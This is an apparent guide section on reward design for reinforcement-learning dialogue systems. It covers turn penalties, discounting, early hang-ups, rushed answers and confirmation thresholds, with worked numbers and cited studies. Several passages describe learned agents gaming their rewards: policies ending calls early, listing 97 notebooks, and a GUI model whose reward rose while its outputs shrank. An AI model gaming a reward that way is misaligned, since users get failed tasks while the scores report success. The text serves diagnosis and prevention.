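20q³ − 5 > −1

which means q above about 0.58. At q = 0.5 the hasty policy averages −2.5 and hanging up scores −1.

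That doesn't make hanging up optimal, because a more patient policy could confirm every value explicitly and ask again after each "no". If the recogniser never mishears a yes or a no, each attempt at a slot takes two turns and the average number of attempts is 1/q, so three slots take an average of 6/q turns. At q = 0.5, with two more turns for presenting the flight and closing, the call averages 14 turns. Without a turn limit, the policy always succeeds eventually, so it scores 6 on average. It beats hanging up as long as q is above about 0.32. Comparing only the hasty policy with hanging up would repeat the mistake in the 1997 rule, where the best policy was missing from the comparison.

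A longer task can change which policy the reward favours, even with a good recogniser. Suppose a form has eleven slots, the system asks for them one at a time, and q is 0.95. Under the same 20-to-1 reward, the hasty policy now takes 13 turns and succeeds in 57 per cent of calls, for an average reward of −1.6. Confirming some or all of the values lowers the average further, because the penalty for the extra turns outweighs the gain from more successes. The best of these policies is therefore to hang up. The benchmark's laptop task also has eleven slots but avoids this outcome because its hand-written policy finishes in far fewer turns. A designer who moves a reward from a short task to a longer one should still redo the calculation.

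The calculation requires an estimate of how long calls will last, and speech researchers were deriving such estimates before most of them used reinforcement learning. Niimi and Nishimoto (1999), in *Mathematical analysis of dialogue control strategies*, related the average number of exchanges in a dialogue to the speech recogniser's performance for four strategies: direct confirmation, indirect confirmation, and two in which the user gives several items at once and the system confirms them either one by one or together. To keep the calculation manageable, they described a dialogue by three counts that add up to the number of items. Three items give 10 possible combinations of counts, whereas tracking the status of each item separately would give 27 states. Because they measured efficiency only in exchanges, a designer still needs a success rate for each strategy before applying S and c.

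*Dynamic choice of robust strategies in dialogue management* (2004) describes a dialogue manager that compares, in each dialogue state, the cost of a more robust strategy with the cost of recovering from a misunderstanding without it. A very robust strategy can be a bad choice in a state where it barely lowers the failure rate. Because the manager chooses for efficiency directly, its designers must supply the costs and failure rates that a reinforcement learner would discover by trial and error.

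These calculations depend on estimates such as q, so it helps to check how large an error would change the answer. In the three-slot booking, the patient policy is better than hanging up whether q is 0.9 or 0.5, so a rough estimate is enough. In the eleven-slot booking, the hasty policy becomes better than hanging up only when q rises above about 0.955. A designer who has measured 0.95 on a few hundred recorded answers can't tell which policy is better, and should expect training runs with slightly different error rates to produce very different behaviour.

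### Rescaling the rewards and shifting them

Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a reinforcement learning course, multiply every reward by a positive constant to bring all values between 0 and 1, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Simple Q-learning would also take the same actions throughout training, given the same random draws and estimates that start at zero, because every estimate is scaled by the same constant. Neural-network learners can behave differently after rescaling, because larger rewards produce larger adjustments to the network.

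Adding a constant to the reward for every turn does change the optimal policy. If the constant is k, a call of T turns gains kT, so the turn penalty is now c − k and longer calls gain more than shorter ones. (Adding a constant once per call, as in the exchange between success bonus and failure penalty, gives every policy the same amount.)

Take S = 20 and c = 1, and consider a call that the system could complete in six turns:

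- Adding 1 to every turn removes the turn penalty, so a success scores 20 however long it takes.
- Adding 2 pays the system a point for every turn. A success on turn 6 now scores 26 and a success on turn 25, the benchmark's limit, scores 45, so the best policy stalls until the last moment.
- Subtracting 3 raises the turn penalty to 4. The six-turn success scores −4, exactly what the system gets for hanging up, and any larger subtraction makes hanging up better even though success was certain.

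A programmer can raise the turn penalty without meaning to alter the task. Programmers commonly tidy up rewards before training by subtracting their average. A six-turn success that scores 14 averages 2.33 per turn, and subtracting that from each turn's reward raises the turn penalty from 1 to 3.33.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks from outside dialogue research, includes a three-state test for this effect, adapted from work by Kostrikov and colleagues. The program can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. In the positive version every step earns +1, so the program should stay as long as possible, and in the negative version every step earns −1, so it should leave at once. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the negative version without having learned anything about the task, but fails on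 the positive one. A designer of dialogue systems could do the same by training one learner under a positive and then a negative reward per turn, with no success bonus, and checking that calls run to the limit in the first case and end immediately in the second. If they don't, the software has a fault that no choice of S and c will fix.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments that show the effect in trained programs. The researchers gave the programs a reward for behaving like recorded examples, and varied whether it was always positive, always negative or could take either sign. With positive rewards, every episode ran to the time limit and the programs never learned the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When an episode could end in several ways, they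 led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards of either sign. A dialogue system with a goodbye action also has several possible endings, since it can end the call with or without a booking. The experiments didn't involve conversation, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a dialogue system, but the arithmetic is the same.

Human judgements don't always determine the constant either. A program can learn a reward from people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case where adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits those choices. When episodes vary in length, that arbitrary constant can determine whether ending one is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to add zero-reward steps after each episode ends. For the flight system, this would mean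 padding every call to 25 turns. The padding only helps if a constant k added to the real turns is also added to the empty ones, because every call then gains 25k and the ranking of policies stays the same.

This calculation identifies the best policy, but training may settle on a worse one. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) gives an example in which a program has to balance a simulated pendulum. When the program minimises costs and an episode can end early, there is a local minimum, a policy that no small change improves, where the program avoids further costs by driving the pendulum to the point where the episode ends. If the calculation favours conversation but the trained system still hangs up, the system may be stuck at a similar local minimum, so the designer should look at the training before changing the reward.

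### Discounting as a hidden turn penalty

Near the start of a call, discounting adds about (1 − γ)S to the turn penalty, where γ is the discount factor and S is the success bonus. At S = 20 and γ = 0.99 this is 0.2, so a system with a stated turn penalty of 1 behaves roughly as though the penalty were 1.2. At γ = 0.95, discounting adds 1, as much as the stated penalty itself.

The break-even rule changes accordingly. Suppose that policy A always takes T turns and succeeds with probability p_A, that B always takes one turn more and succeeds with probability p_B, and that F is zero. The extra turn costs γᵀc, and the expected bonus changes from γᵀ⁻¹p_A S to γᵀp_B S. B is therefore better if

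p_B > p_A/γ + c/S

The term c/S is the break-even point, and dividing p_A by γ accounts for discounting. The next table shows how many percentage points an extra turn must add to the success rate when A already succeeds in 90 per cent of calls.

| Discount factor | S/c = 20 | S/c = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 15.0 (impossible) | 10.5 (impossible) |

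At γ = 0.9, even a question that guaranteed success would not be worth asking, because A's success rate can rise by only 10 points. The right-hand column also shows that a designer can't escape the hidden penalty by raising the bonus, because the penalty rises in proportion. At S/c = 200 and γ = 0.95, the stated weights suggest that a question is worth asking if it raises the success rate by half a percentage point, but under the optimal policy it must raise the rate by more than five points.

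The day-and-month system earns no bonus and receives penalties for wrong values and empty slots at the end, so discounting favours asking another question, which postpones those penalties. The thresholds of 1.5 and 4 depend on the version in Barzilay's slides, which adds up the penalties without discounting. With γ = 0.95 and the other numbers unchanged, separate questions give the lowest total penalty until Wi reaches about 1.6, and hanging up does so only above about 4.3. With these penalties, a designer who lowered γ to get shorter calls would get a system slightly more willing to ask questions.

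## Detecting policies that end the conversation too soon

A designer who has calculated which behaviour the reward weights favour still has to check what the trained system does. A policy can end a conversation too soon by hanging up or by giving a rushed answer. A hang-up is obvious in a recording, but a rushed answer is harder to notice because the caller does hear some flights and the log may show a success.

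### The flight system that first learned to hang up

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's flight-information experiment, published in 2000, is the classic example of a system hanging up too soon. Its reward had the four terms described earlier, for turns, records retrieved, records presented and success. The state recorded which slots the caller had filled, how many flights the last search had returned and whether the system had presented any. The system could ask an open question, ask for one slot, search, present the results, ask the caller to relax a constraint, or end the conversation.

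A simulator played the caller. According to Frampton and Lemon, it answered the greeting with zero, one or two values and chose its later answers at random, with probabilities that depended on the system's last question. It never changed a value during a call. The researchers estimated the probabilities for answers to the greeting from recorded dialogues. They set the other probabilities by intuition because the recordings contained no questions that asked callers to add or relax a constraint. They simulated no recognition errors.

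The system trained for 100 epochs, or rounds of simulated dialogues, and explored 111 states. It first learned to close the call immediately, because that incurred a much lower penalty than behaving at random.

The difference probably came from the penalties for data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an untrained system picks each of its six kinds of action equally often. It closes on one turn in six, so its calls last six turns on average. It earns the success bonus only if it searches and then presents flights before closing, which happens in a quarter of calls. With a bonus of 20 and a turn penalty of 1, random behaviour scores 5 − 6 = −1 before the data penalties, the same as closing at once. If a search without constraints returns 200 flights, and the reward subtracts a point for each flight presented after the third, presenting them all loses 197 points. Doing so in one call out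 of twenty lowers the average by almost ten points.

The system then improved, and after about 1,000 dialogues it had learned to ask callers to relax a constraint. After 23 epochs it reached its final strategy, which asks for the origin, destination and airline before searching, and it kept that strategy for the remaining 77 epochs. Such systems usually improve backwards from the end of the call. Once the system has learned to present a short list and then close, a search that produces a short list becomes valuable, and so do the questions that narrow the search.

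This experiment is good evidence that hanging up can be a temporary stage in training, but weaker evidence about the quality of the final strategy. Frampton and Lemon point out that the researchers reported no average score and no comparison with another strategy. The researchers also tested the system on the simulator used to train it, not with human callers.

### A passing stage or the best policy

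The flight system stopped hanging up after more training, with no change to its reward. More training can't fix the problem when hanging up is the optimal policy under the reward. Recordings of the hang-ups would sound identical whether the policy was undertrained or optimal, so the designer needs another way to tell the two cases apart.

The easiest test requires no training. The designer writes a simple policy by hand, runs it against the same simulator and calculates its average score. Ending the call immediately scores −F − c, where F is the failure penalty and c the turn penalty. If the handwritten policy's average is higher, ending the call immediately can't be optimal, so if the learned policy does this, the fault lies in the training. With a bonus of 20 and success in about half the calls, 400 simulated calls are enough to estimate the average to within about a point.

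Even a weak hand-written policy can outscore one that hangs up immediately. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a system to book cinema tickets with a success bonus of 40, a failure penalty of 10 and a penalty of 1 per turn. They also wrote a simple rule-based agent, which succeeded in 18.3 per cent of calls. Hanging up on the first turn would score −11, and the rule-based agent beats that if its calls average fewer than about ten turns.

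A low score for the hand-written policy proves much less, because there may be a better policy that nobody has written. For example, in the three-slot booking with a poor recogniser, the hasty policy scored below hanging up, but the patient one scored well above it.

A designer can also start training from a sensible policy instead of a random one. If the system keeps completing bookings and improves, it had been ending conversations early because of how it was learning. If it gradually goes back to ending them at once, the reward is the most likely cause. An unstable learning algorithm can also lose a good policy, so it is worth repeating the run a few times and scoring the starting policy as well.

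Training for longer is the obvious way to test whether the reward favours hanging up early, but the result can be inconclusive if the system never succeeds. The flight system had six kinds of action and counted any presented data as success, so it could succeed by chance fairly often. Lipton and colleagues' system had 39 actions and needed a booking that satisfied the user. In their experiments, a learner that explored at random never succeeded in thousands of dialogues. Their more sophisticated methods also never succeeded without some recorded successes to start from, although a single successful dialogue could be enough. If a learner never receives the bonus, all its dialogues are failures and the shortest scores highest, so it may still hang up after 10,000 calls even when the reward favours completing the task.

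### A shop assistant that lists 97 notebooks

Pietquin (2008), in *Optimising Spoken Dialogue Strategies within the Reinforcement Learning Paradigm*, gives an example of a rushed answer. His system helps a customer choose from a database of 350 computers. The customer can state preferences on seven features: notebook or desktop, PC or Mac, processor type, processor speed, memory, disk size and brand. When the dialogue closes, the system automatically presents the results of the last search. Unlike the flight experiment, this one simulated recognition errors.

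The reward combined a penalty for dialogue length, a term for the recogniser's confidence and a measure of success. In the first experiment, Pietquin measured success by counting how many values each presented computer shared with the customer's goal and taking the highest count.

The learned policy greeted the customer, searched using whatever the customer said, and presented the results. In the published example, the customer says "I'd like to buy a Notebook" and the system offers all 97 notebooks in the database. The reward did not penalize long answers, so the policy behaved as the earlier calculation with 40 flights predicts.

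Pietquin then measured success by the average match over all the computers presented, and added a state variable that recorded whether the last search had returned many results or few. In a third experiment he also counted database searches as turns. He ran each learned policy for 10,000 simulated dialogues.

| Length charged by | Success measured by | User turns | Searches | Best match | Average match |
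|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | Best match | 2.25 | 1.10 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| User turns | Average match | 5.75 | 3.13 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| User turns and searches | Average match | 6.77 | 1.22 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

In the example from the second experiment, the system asks an open question, then asks about memory, confirms what it has heard and offers three computers. When searches also counted as turns, it asked more questions before its first search.

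The longer dialogues take 3.5 more turns but gain nothing under the original success measure, because the best match is 6.7 in both of the first two rows. Ignoring any difference in the confidence term, the rushed policy scores higher under that measure no matter how the designer weights length against success, so training it for longer would not have helped.

Pietquin changed the success measure and the state together, so we can't tell from his results how much each change contributed. The new state variable could not have been enough by itself, because the old measure scored a list by its best match, and adding computers to a list never lowers that score. Even if the system could detect that it had 97 results, narrowing them down would not have raised its score. With only the new measure, the system might have asked more questions, but it could not have used the length of the list to decide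 when to stop.

### What a lenient success test lets through

The flight experiment counted any presented data as a success, so once recognition errors exist, wrong answers count as successes too. Confirming a value then adds a turn and gains nothing, so the optimal policy never confirms. If the recogniser gets each of three slots right four times in five, only 51 per cent of callers hear flights for the trip they asked for, but every call could still be logged as a success.

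The penalty for long answers can even make an error raise the system's score. In the earlier example, 40 flights leave from Boston and the system loses one point for each flight it presents after the third. If it mishears Boston as Austin, and only three flights leave from Austin, it scores 37 points more than if it had heard the right city. If no flights leave from Austin on Friday, the system can ask the caller to accept another airline or departure time, and it has a success as soon as it finds a flight from Austin.

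Stricter tests close these gaps. In *Deep Dyna-Q* (2018), where people booked cinema tickets, a dialogue succeeded only if the booking met all the user's constraints. *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (2017) also requires the system to answer the user's questions. Hand-written policies can close too early as well. In one example from that paper, a hand-written policy asks six questions, books three tickets and says thank you, but the dialogue counts as a failure because the user still had questions.

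Random behaviour passes a strict success test less often, so the system may take longer to learn that continuing a conversation can earn more reward than ending it, and may keep ending conversations early for longer. If a designer tightens the test and the system starts ending conversations immediately, the designer should score a hand-written policy under the new test before loosening it.

### Other documented cases

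A short search of the literature found only three dialogue systems reported or suspected to end conversations too soon, all with simulated users. They are the flight system, the computer shop and a film recommender whose developers only suspected early closing. These results are weak evidence of how common the problem is, since developers who see a system end conversations early during training may fix it and report only the final version.

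Bernard, Kostric and Balog (2024) trained three policies for the film recommender in *IAI MovieBot 2.0*. One used A2C, the algorithm that did badly on the benchmark's laptop task, and two used DQN. The A2C policy succeeded in 1.9 per cent of conversations, and its conversations averaged 3.2 utterances. The better DQN policy succeeded in 50.4 per cent and averaged 17.1 utterances. Bernard and colleagues write that the A2C policy may have been ending conversations before it could recommend anything.

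Their reward may explain why the policies hung up early. A conversation scored 100 if the user accepted a recommendation, −100 if the system made none and −1,000 if a software error occurred while the system was updating its record of the dialogue. Ignoring any reward per turn, hanging up scores better on average than continuing if the chance of such an error is above about 18 per cent, even when the conversation would otherwise certainly succeed. The record failed to update correctly in 30.5 per cent of the better DQN policy's conversations and 62.8 per cent of the other's, so hanging up may have been a sensible response to unreliable software. However, the published average rewards don't follow from these scores and failure rates, so this explanation is a guess.

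In a more recent example from outside dialogue, *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a model to navigate computer screens by clicking over several turns, with a reward that depended mainly on the last turn. Early in one training run, the model's outputs became much shorter while its reward rose rapidly. The model was collecting the reward without learning a useful sequence of clicks. The researchers then removed most actions other than clicking to make the model less likely to end tasks too early.

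### Signs in the call records

The easiest sign to check is a cluster of calls at the minimum length. In Pietquin's computer shop, a dialogue needs at least two user turns, one for the greeting and one for the results, and the first policy averaged 2.25. It therefore averaged a quarter of a question per dialogue after the greeting, so at least three-quarters of its dialogues contained no further question. Plotting the lengths, with successful and failed calls shown separately, is better than relying on the average, because a few long calls can hide a cluster of very short ones.

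An average return that stays close to −F − c, the score for closing on the first turn, points to a system that hangs up in nearly every call. A higher average doesn't rule out frequent hang-ups. Lipton and colleagues' plain DQN learner succeeded in 26.9 per cent of simulated calls and had an average reward of 0.87, far above the −11 for hanging up. But if the reward is a simple sum of its three terms, the calls averaged only 2.6 turns. If the successful bookings took six turns each, the failed calls lasted about 1.3. The paper reports no hang-ups, and the calls would be a turn longer if the software did not apply the turn penalty to the last turn. Even so, averages like these are a good reason to check some of the failed calls.

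To detect rushed answers, the designer should record how many slots are empty at each offer and how many items the system presents. An empty slot is not always a fault. Pietquin's improved policy offered its three computers when it knew only four of the seven attributes, and asking for the brand would have wasted the customer's time. The 97 notebooks were a problem because the system knew only one attribute and the list was far too long to read out.

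Plotting call length, reward and success rate together during training also helps. A system that is learning well often produces shorter calls as its reward rises, so falling length alone doesn't show that the policy is ending calls too soon. If calls get shorter while the success rate stays flat or falls, the system is probably ending them before the task is done. If the recorded success rate rises as well, the designer should still check a sample of calls by hand, because a lenient test would count rushed calls as successes.

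In trials with people, the records must also show who ended the dialogue. The testers in *Deep Dyna-Q* could leave whenever they thought the dialogue was unlikely to succeed or had dragged on too long, and the researchers counted those dialogues as failures. In one example, a tester gives up because the system keeps repeating the same question. A short failed dialogue like that one could look as if the system had ended it, when in fact the system had kept going without making progress.

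### When ending early is right

Some calls are not worth continuing, and a system that never ends them is badly designed too. If the recogniser can't make out what a caller says, every further question uses up her time without bringing her closer to a ticket. By the earlier calculation, even the patient policy for the three-slot booking scores lower than hanging up immediately when the recogniser gets fewer than about a third of the values right.

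A caller who still needs a ticket is better served by a transfer to a person than by the call ending. A reward that scores both outcomes as the same failure doesn't reflect this difference. In Frampton and Lemon's four-slot system, the penalty was 50 for a transfer and 100 if the caller hung up. Suppose that carrying on would take six more turns and end either in success or with the caller hanging up. Carrying on is then better than an immediate transfer only if the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. Raising the transfer penalty to 100 would lower this threshold to 12.5 per cent. The designer can therefore set the transfer penalty by deciding how low the chance of success should be before the system transfers the caller.

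A transfer also helps the caller more if it comes early, because failed questions beforehand only add to her wait. Before treating frequent transfers in the first few turns as a fault, a designer should therefore check which callers the system transferred.

Some designs reward the system for ending the conversation. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a language model as a tutor, lets only the tutor end the lesson, and gives it a reward of 0.1 for ending before the length limit, to discourage overly long dialogues. Because the tutor receives this reward whether or not the student has learned anything, only the other parts of its reward can give it an incentive to continue until the student has learned.

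In simulation, a designer can test whether a learned policy ends calls too soon. She takes the calls it ended without a booking, returns each one to the moment before it closed, and lets a hand-written policy that keeps trying continue with the same simulated caller. Suppose the hand-written policy needs six more turns on average, and the reward has a success bonus of 20, a turn penalty of 1 and no failure penalty. If 30 per cent of the continued calls end in a booking, continuing scores 0 on average, compared with −1 for closing, so the learned policy was wrong to end these calls as a group. If only 20 per cent do, continuing scores −2 and closing was right.

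She should repeat the comparison separately for calls with good and poor recognition, because a policy that correctly ends calls on a bad line may also end calls too soon when recognition is good. The results depend on the simulator's error rate, so she should first check that rate against recordings from the telephone line the system will use.

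## Detecting too much confirmation and too little

A policy that collects every value before ending the call can still confirm too much or too little. It may ask "Did you say Boston?" after every clearly spoken city, or book a flight from Austin without checking that it heard the city correctly. Either habit may be a fault, depending on how often the recogniser is wrong. The designer therefore needs to know the error rate above which an explicit confirmation raises the expected reward.

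### When an explicit confirmation pays

Suppose the system has just heard a value that is wrong with probability e, and every other value in the call is right. If it accepts the value, the booking fails with probability e. If it asks the caller to confirm, it uses one turn, plus another to ask again when the value is wrong. Assume for now that this repair always works. The confirmation then prevents a failure with probability e and takes 1 + e turns on average, so it raises the expected reward when

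e(S + F) > c(1 + e)

which rearranges to

e > c/(S + F − c)

With a turn penalty of 1 and no failure penalty, the threshold is 7.7 per cent at a success bonus of 14, 5.3 per cent at 20 and 2.2 per cent at 47. A failure penalty lowers the threshold as much as an equal increase in the bonus, so a bonus of 20 with a failure penalty of 27 also gives 2.2 per cent.

The earlier break-even point of one error in 20 calls is slightly lower because it is based on a caller who rejects the wrong city and gives the right one in the same turn ("No, Boston").

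If a repair works with probability r and the booking fails whenever the repair does, the threshold rises to c/(r(S + F) − c). At S = 20, the threshold rises from 5.3 to 11.1 per cent if repairs work half the time.

A natural assumption is that the recogniser mishears the second answer as often as the first, so that r = 1 − e. The condition becomes

e(1 − e)(S + F) > c(1 + e)

At S = 20 this holds for error rates between 5.6 and 89 per cent. The lower limit has hardly changed, but there is now an upper limit because at such high error rates the repeated answer is almost certain to be wrong too. A system that keeps checking each new value until the caller says yes has the same two limits. It always gets the value right eventually but needs (1 + e)/(1 − e) extra turns on average, and multiplying both sides of its condition by 1 − e gives the condition above.

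The recogniser can also mishear the "yes" or "no". A missed "no" leaves the error uncorrected, and a missed "yes" wastes a turn on repair. The table gives the lowest error rate at which confirming is worthwhile under each assumption, with c = 1 and F = 0.

| Assumption about the repair | S = 14 | S = 20 | S = 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works, in one extra turn | 7.7% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Caller corrects the value as she says "no" | 7.1% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
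| System mishears the second answer as often as the first | 8.5% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| System mishears 5% of yes/no answers | 8.5% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Works four times in five | 9.8% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Works half the time | 16.7% | 11.1% | 4.4% |

Repairs may be less reliable with human callers than with a simulator. In Frampton and Lemon's 2008 trial with people, users tended to get irritated when the system asked the same thing again after a failure. They then spoke in an exaggerated way that caused more recognition errors.

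Under these thresholds, a question that sounds redundant can be worth asking. In the earlier example with belief states, Boston still had a 7 per cent chance of being wrong after the caller rejected Austin. At S = 20 the best policy would then ask "Did you say Boston?", but at S = 14 it would move on to the destination. The extra question follows directly from the size of the bonus, though a listener might call it a fault in the policy.

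### Deciding which values to check

In a workshop talk, Williams (2010) gave recognition accuracies for answers that fit what the recogniser was set up to expect. The recogniser got 99.8 per cent of yes/no answers right but 85.1 per cent of answers naming a city and state. Both figures favour confirming cities, because an error rate of about 15 per cent is well above the usual thresholds and the system can almost always understand the reply to a confirmation.

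However, that error rate is an average over clear and unclear answers. Recognisers also give each result a confidence level, which indicates how likely it is to be right. Suppose the recogniser marks 80 per cent of cities as high-confidence and gets 4 per cent of those wrong, and marks the rest as low-confidence and gets 59 per cent of them wrong. The overall error rate is still 15 per cent. At S = 20, confirming only the low-confidence cities raises the expected reward by 2.04 points, compared with 1.85 for confirming every city. At S = 47, confirming every city is better, raising the expected reward by 5.90 points, compared with 5.23 for confirming only the low-confidence ones. With the same recogniser, the larger bonus therefore raises the share of cities the best policy confirms from 20 to 100 per cent.

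A policy can only confirm selectively if its state includes the confidence level. If the state records each slot only as unknown, known or confirmed, the policy has to treat all unconfirmed cities alike. In the example at S = 20, it would confirm all of them, four-fifths of them needlessly. The solution is to add the confidence level to the state rather than change the reward. In *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, Williams (2010) describes recognition errors as impossible to detect reliably, so even a policy that uses confidence well will check some correct values and accept some wrong ones.

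The threshold also changes when one question covers several values. If the system reads back four values together, and one further turn is enough to fix any errors, the confirmation is worthwhile when the chance of at least one error exceeds 5.3 per cent. With independent errors, that means each value is wrong more than 1.3 per cent of the time. A designer who applied the single-value threshold to a question like "You want to fly from Boston to New York on Friday morning?" would wrongly judge it excessive.

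Errors in other slots push the threshold up, because fixing one value doesn't help if another ruins the booking. With three slots, each wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and S = 20, confirming only one lowers the expected reward by 0.03 points, while confirming all three raises it by 0.11. The differences are small, but they could mislead a learning algorithm that tries one extra confirmation at a time.

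### Why a policy confirms too much

A large success bonus or a small turn penalty most directly causes too much confirmation. When the bonus S is 200 times the turn penalty c, the optimal policy confirms any value with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so it asks about values that are almost certainly right. With no turn penalty, as in the leisure system of Singh and colleagues, confirming raises the expected score at any error rate above zero, and even a useless confirmation leaves the score unchanged.

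When a reward gives points for confirmation itself, whether to confirm no longer depends on the error rate. Under Frampton and Lemon's 2006 reward, searching with every slot confirmed earned 100 points and searching with any slot unconfirmed lost 75, a gap equal to the penalty for 35 turns. Suppose the recogniser is perfect and the caller answers one question at a time. If the system asks its four questions and then searches, it takes five turns and scores −100. If it confirms each of the first three values implicitly while asking for the next, and adds a sixth turn to confirm the last, it scores 70, even though the added turn provides no new information.

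All three policies learned with this reward confirmed every slot, as the calculation predicts. It is impossible to say how many of those confirmations were useful, because the simulated callers had no particular cities in mind. Confirmed slots may be more likely to be right on average, but that doesn't mean every slot needs confirming.

The same bias can affect a comparison between finished policies. Henderson and colleagues' test reward gave as many points for confirming a slot as for filling it. A system that recorded four correct values and searched after five turns would score 95, and adding four explicit confirmations would raise its score to 191. Frampton and Lemon's best policy averaged 191.16 on this measure, and Henderson and colleagues' own policy averaged 140.3. A policy could lose 50 points just by leaving two correct values unconfirmed, so the gap doesn't show that the lower-scoring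 policy made more wrong bookings.

Henderson and colleagues trained their policy on users' satisfaction scores and a small turn penalty, with no points for confirmation. Frampton and Lemon suggest that satisfaction might sometimes be higher when the system confirms fewer slots, because on a line with many errors each further check annoys the caller. They offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

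By contrast, in the 1999 train-timetable study by Singh and colleagues, which based its reward on callers' opinions, the estimated value of a state grew roughly in proportion to the number of confirmed slots. This suggests that callers were more satisfied when more slots were confirmed. It doesn't prove that the confirmations caused the satisfaction, because a good phone line would produce both.

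A policy may also repeat one confirmation because nothing in its state has changed. If the caller's reply is unintelligible, the slot stays "known", and a policy that assigns one action to each state repeats the same question. Frampton and Lemon found that the policy whose state included only the status of the slots always repeated its last question or confirmation when progress stalled. Policies whose state also included the type of the last utterance learned to move to another slot or give help, and finished sooner. A designer who finds long runs of the same confirmation should check the state before raising the turn penalty.

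Some confirmations make no sense at any error rate, such as "Did you say Boston?" to a caller who has not mentioned a city. Frampton and Lemon blocked the most obvious cases with a rule that let their systems confirm only filled slots. But a recognition error can fill a slot the caller never mentioned, and the rule then lets the system ask about it.

*Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Dialogue Management*, by Williams, Poupart and Young, splits the dialogue state into separate components and lists more nuanced reward functions among the benefits. If one component records what the caller has mentioned, the reward can subtract more when the system asks her to confirm something she never brought up. The system can't observe that component, so it weights the extra penalty by the probability it assigns to her not having mentioned the item.

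For example, suppose the penalty is 1 point for an ordinary confirmation and 3 points for confirming something the caller didn't mention. If the system estimates a 90 per cent chance that the caller named a departure city, the expected penalty is 1.2 points, and at S = 20 the confirmation threshold rises from 5.3 to 6.3 per cent. If it estimates a 50 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 2 points and the threshold is 10.5 per cent. The higher threshold favours asking "Where are you flying from?", which makes sense to the caller whether or not they have already named a city. But the extra penalty also discourages confirmation of the values that are most likely to be recognition errors.

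### Why a policy skips confirmation

High turn penalties have the opposite effect to a large success bonus and lead to too little confirmation. In Paek and Chickering's browser, a confirmation that always leads to the right command scores 25. Executing the top guess, which is right with probability p, scores 200p − 100 on average, so confirming is better only if p is below 62.5 per cent. The optimal policy would therefore execute a command that had one chance in three of being wrong. Frampton and Lemon describe a typical hand-written rule that executes a command when confidence exceeds 95 per cent, which is far too cautious under this reward. The learned behaviour may be better than that rule for "go back", which the user can undo with a word, but users would not want it for buying a ticket.

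Confirmation is useless in a simulator without recognition errors, because e is zero and the threshold is above zero for any turn penalty. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's flight system had no confirmation action, so no choice of weights could have made it check a city.

Simulated callers who never object have a similar effect, even when the simulator includes errors. If the caller answers "yes" to "Did you say Austin?" even when she named another city, the question uses a turn and catches no errors. If she objects to only half of the wrong values, the confirmation threshold doubles to 10.5 per cent at S = 20. A designer can test for this in a few minutes by asking the simulated caller to confirm wrong values and counting how often she answers "no".

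The opposite assumption is just as damaging to explicit confirmation. With the standard reward, an implicit confirmation is almost free. Suppose callers notice and correct an implicitly confirmed error with probability n, using one extra turn. Explicit confirmation, with a repair that always works, then scores higher only if

e(1 − n) > c/(S + F − c)

At S = 20 and n = 0.8, an explicit question is worthwhile only if the recogniser is wrong more than 26 per cent of the time. At n = 0.5, the threshold is 10.5 per cent. If the simulated callers always object to a wrong city in the next question, the trained policy will never ask explicitly, and human callers who let the mistake pass will get the wrong flight. The estimate of n therefore needs at least as much care as the choice of S.

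The choice of success measure can also change the amount of confirmation, as it did in Pietquin's computer-shop task. He kept the simulated recogniser's error rate constant and recorded how often each learned policy used each action. The figures below are averages per dialogue, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Success measured by | Length charged by | Single-value confirmations | Confirmations of all values | Share of user turns |
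|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | User turns | 0.14 | 0.00 | 6% |
| Average match | User turns | 0.31 | 1.12 | 25% |
| Average match | User turns and searches | 0.33 | 1.32 | 24% |

The policy that offered 97 notebooks after one answer hardly ever confirmed values. Its searches used only high-confidence values, and one was usually enough, so the system didn't need an extra turn to confirm a doubtful one. Once the reward depended on the average match, the system needed several values, and confirmations rose tenfold.

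Part of that increase came from the new policies' frequent use of open questions such as "Do you have any other preference?", which can bring several values at once. Pietquin's simulator multiplied the confidence levels of values given together and counted 0.8 or more as high. Three values at 0.9 each therefore have a combined confidence of 0.73, which counts as low. The policies saved turns by asking open questions, but then used one to read all the values back. The second and third policies both used about a quarter of the user's turns for checking, though a designer who saw only the number of confirmations might think the third was more cautious.

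### Adding recognition errors to the training

Pietquin and Renals, in *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems*, gave an earlier version of the computer shop a more detailed simulated recogniser. Earlier systems that modelled errors at all typically used a single error rate, but this one used different rates for different kinds of answer, such as digits, dates and unrestricted speech. For each value the simulated customer gave, the program drew a random number. If the number was below the error rate, the program substituted another value of the same kind and drew a confidence level from the distribution for wrong results. Otherwise it kept the value and drew the confidence level from the distribution for correct results. The two distributions overlapped, so no confidence cut-off could separate all the errors from the correct values.

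The learned policy asked for the memory size before the brand, but was otherwise broadly what the researchers would have expected without the recogniser model. About four values were usually enough for a satisfactory search, and without the model the system would have been equally likely to ask for any of them.

Pietquin and Renals attribute this order partly to the confirmations it avoids, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose the recogniser gets 5 per cent of memory sizes and 15 per cent of brands wrong. At S = 20 the system can accept the memory size unchecked, so that slot takes one turn. The brand needs a confirmation and sometimes a repair, so it takes 2.15 turns on average. If both values would narrow the search equally well, asking for the memory size saves more than a turn. A policy may therefore make few confirmations because it asks for values that are easier to recognise or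 because it accepts doubtful brands, and counting confirmations alone would not distinguish the two.

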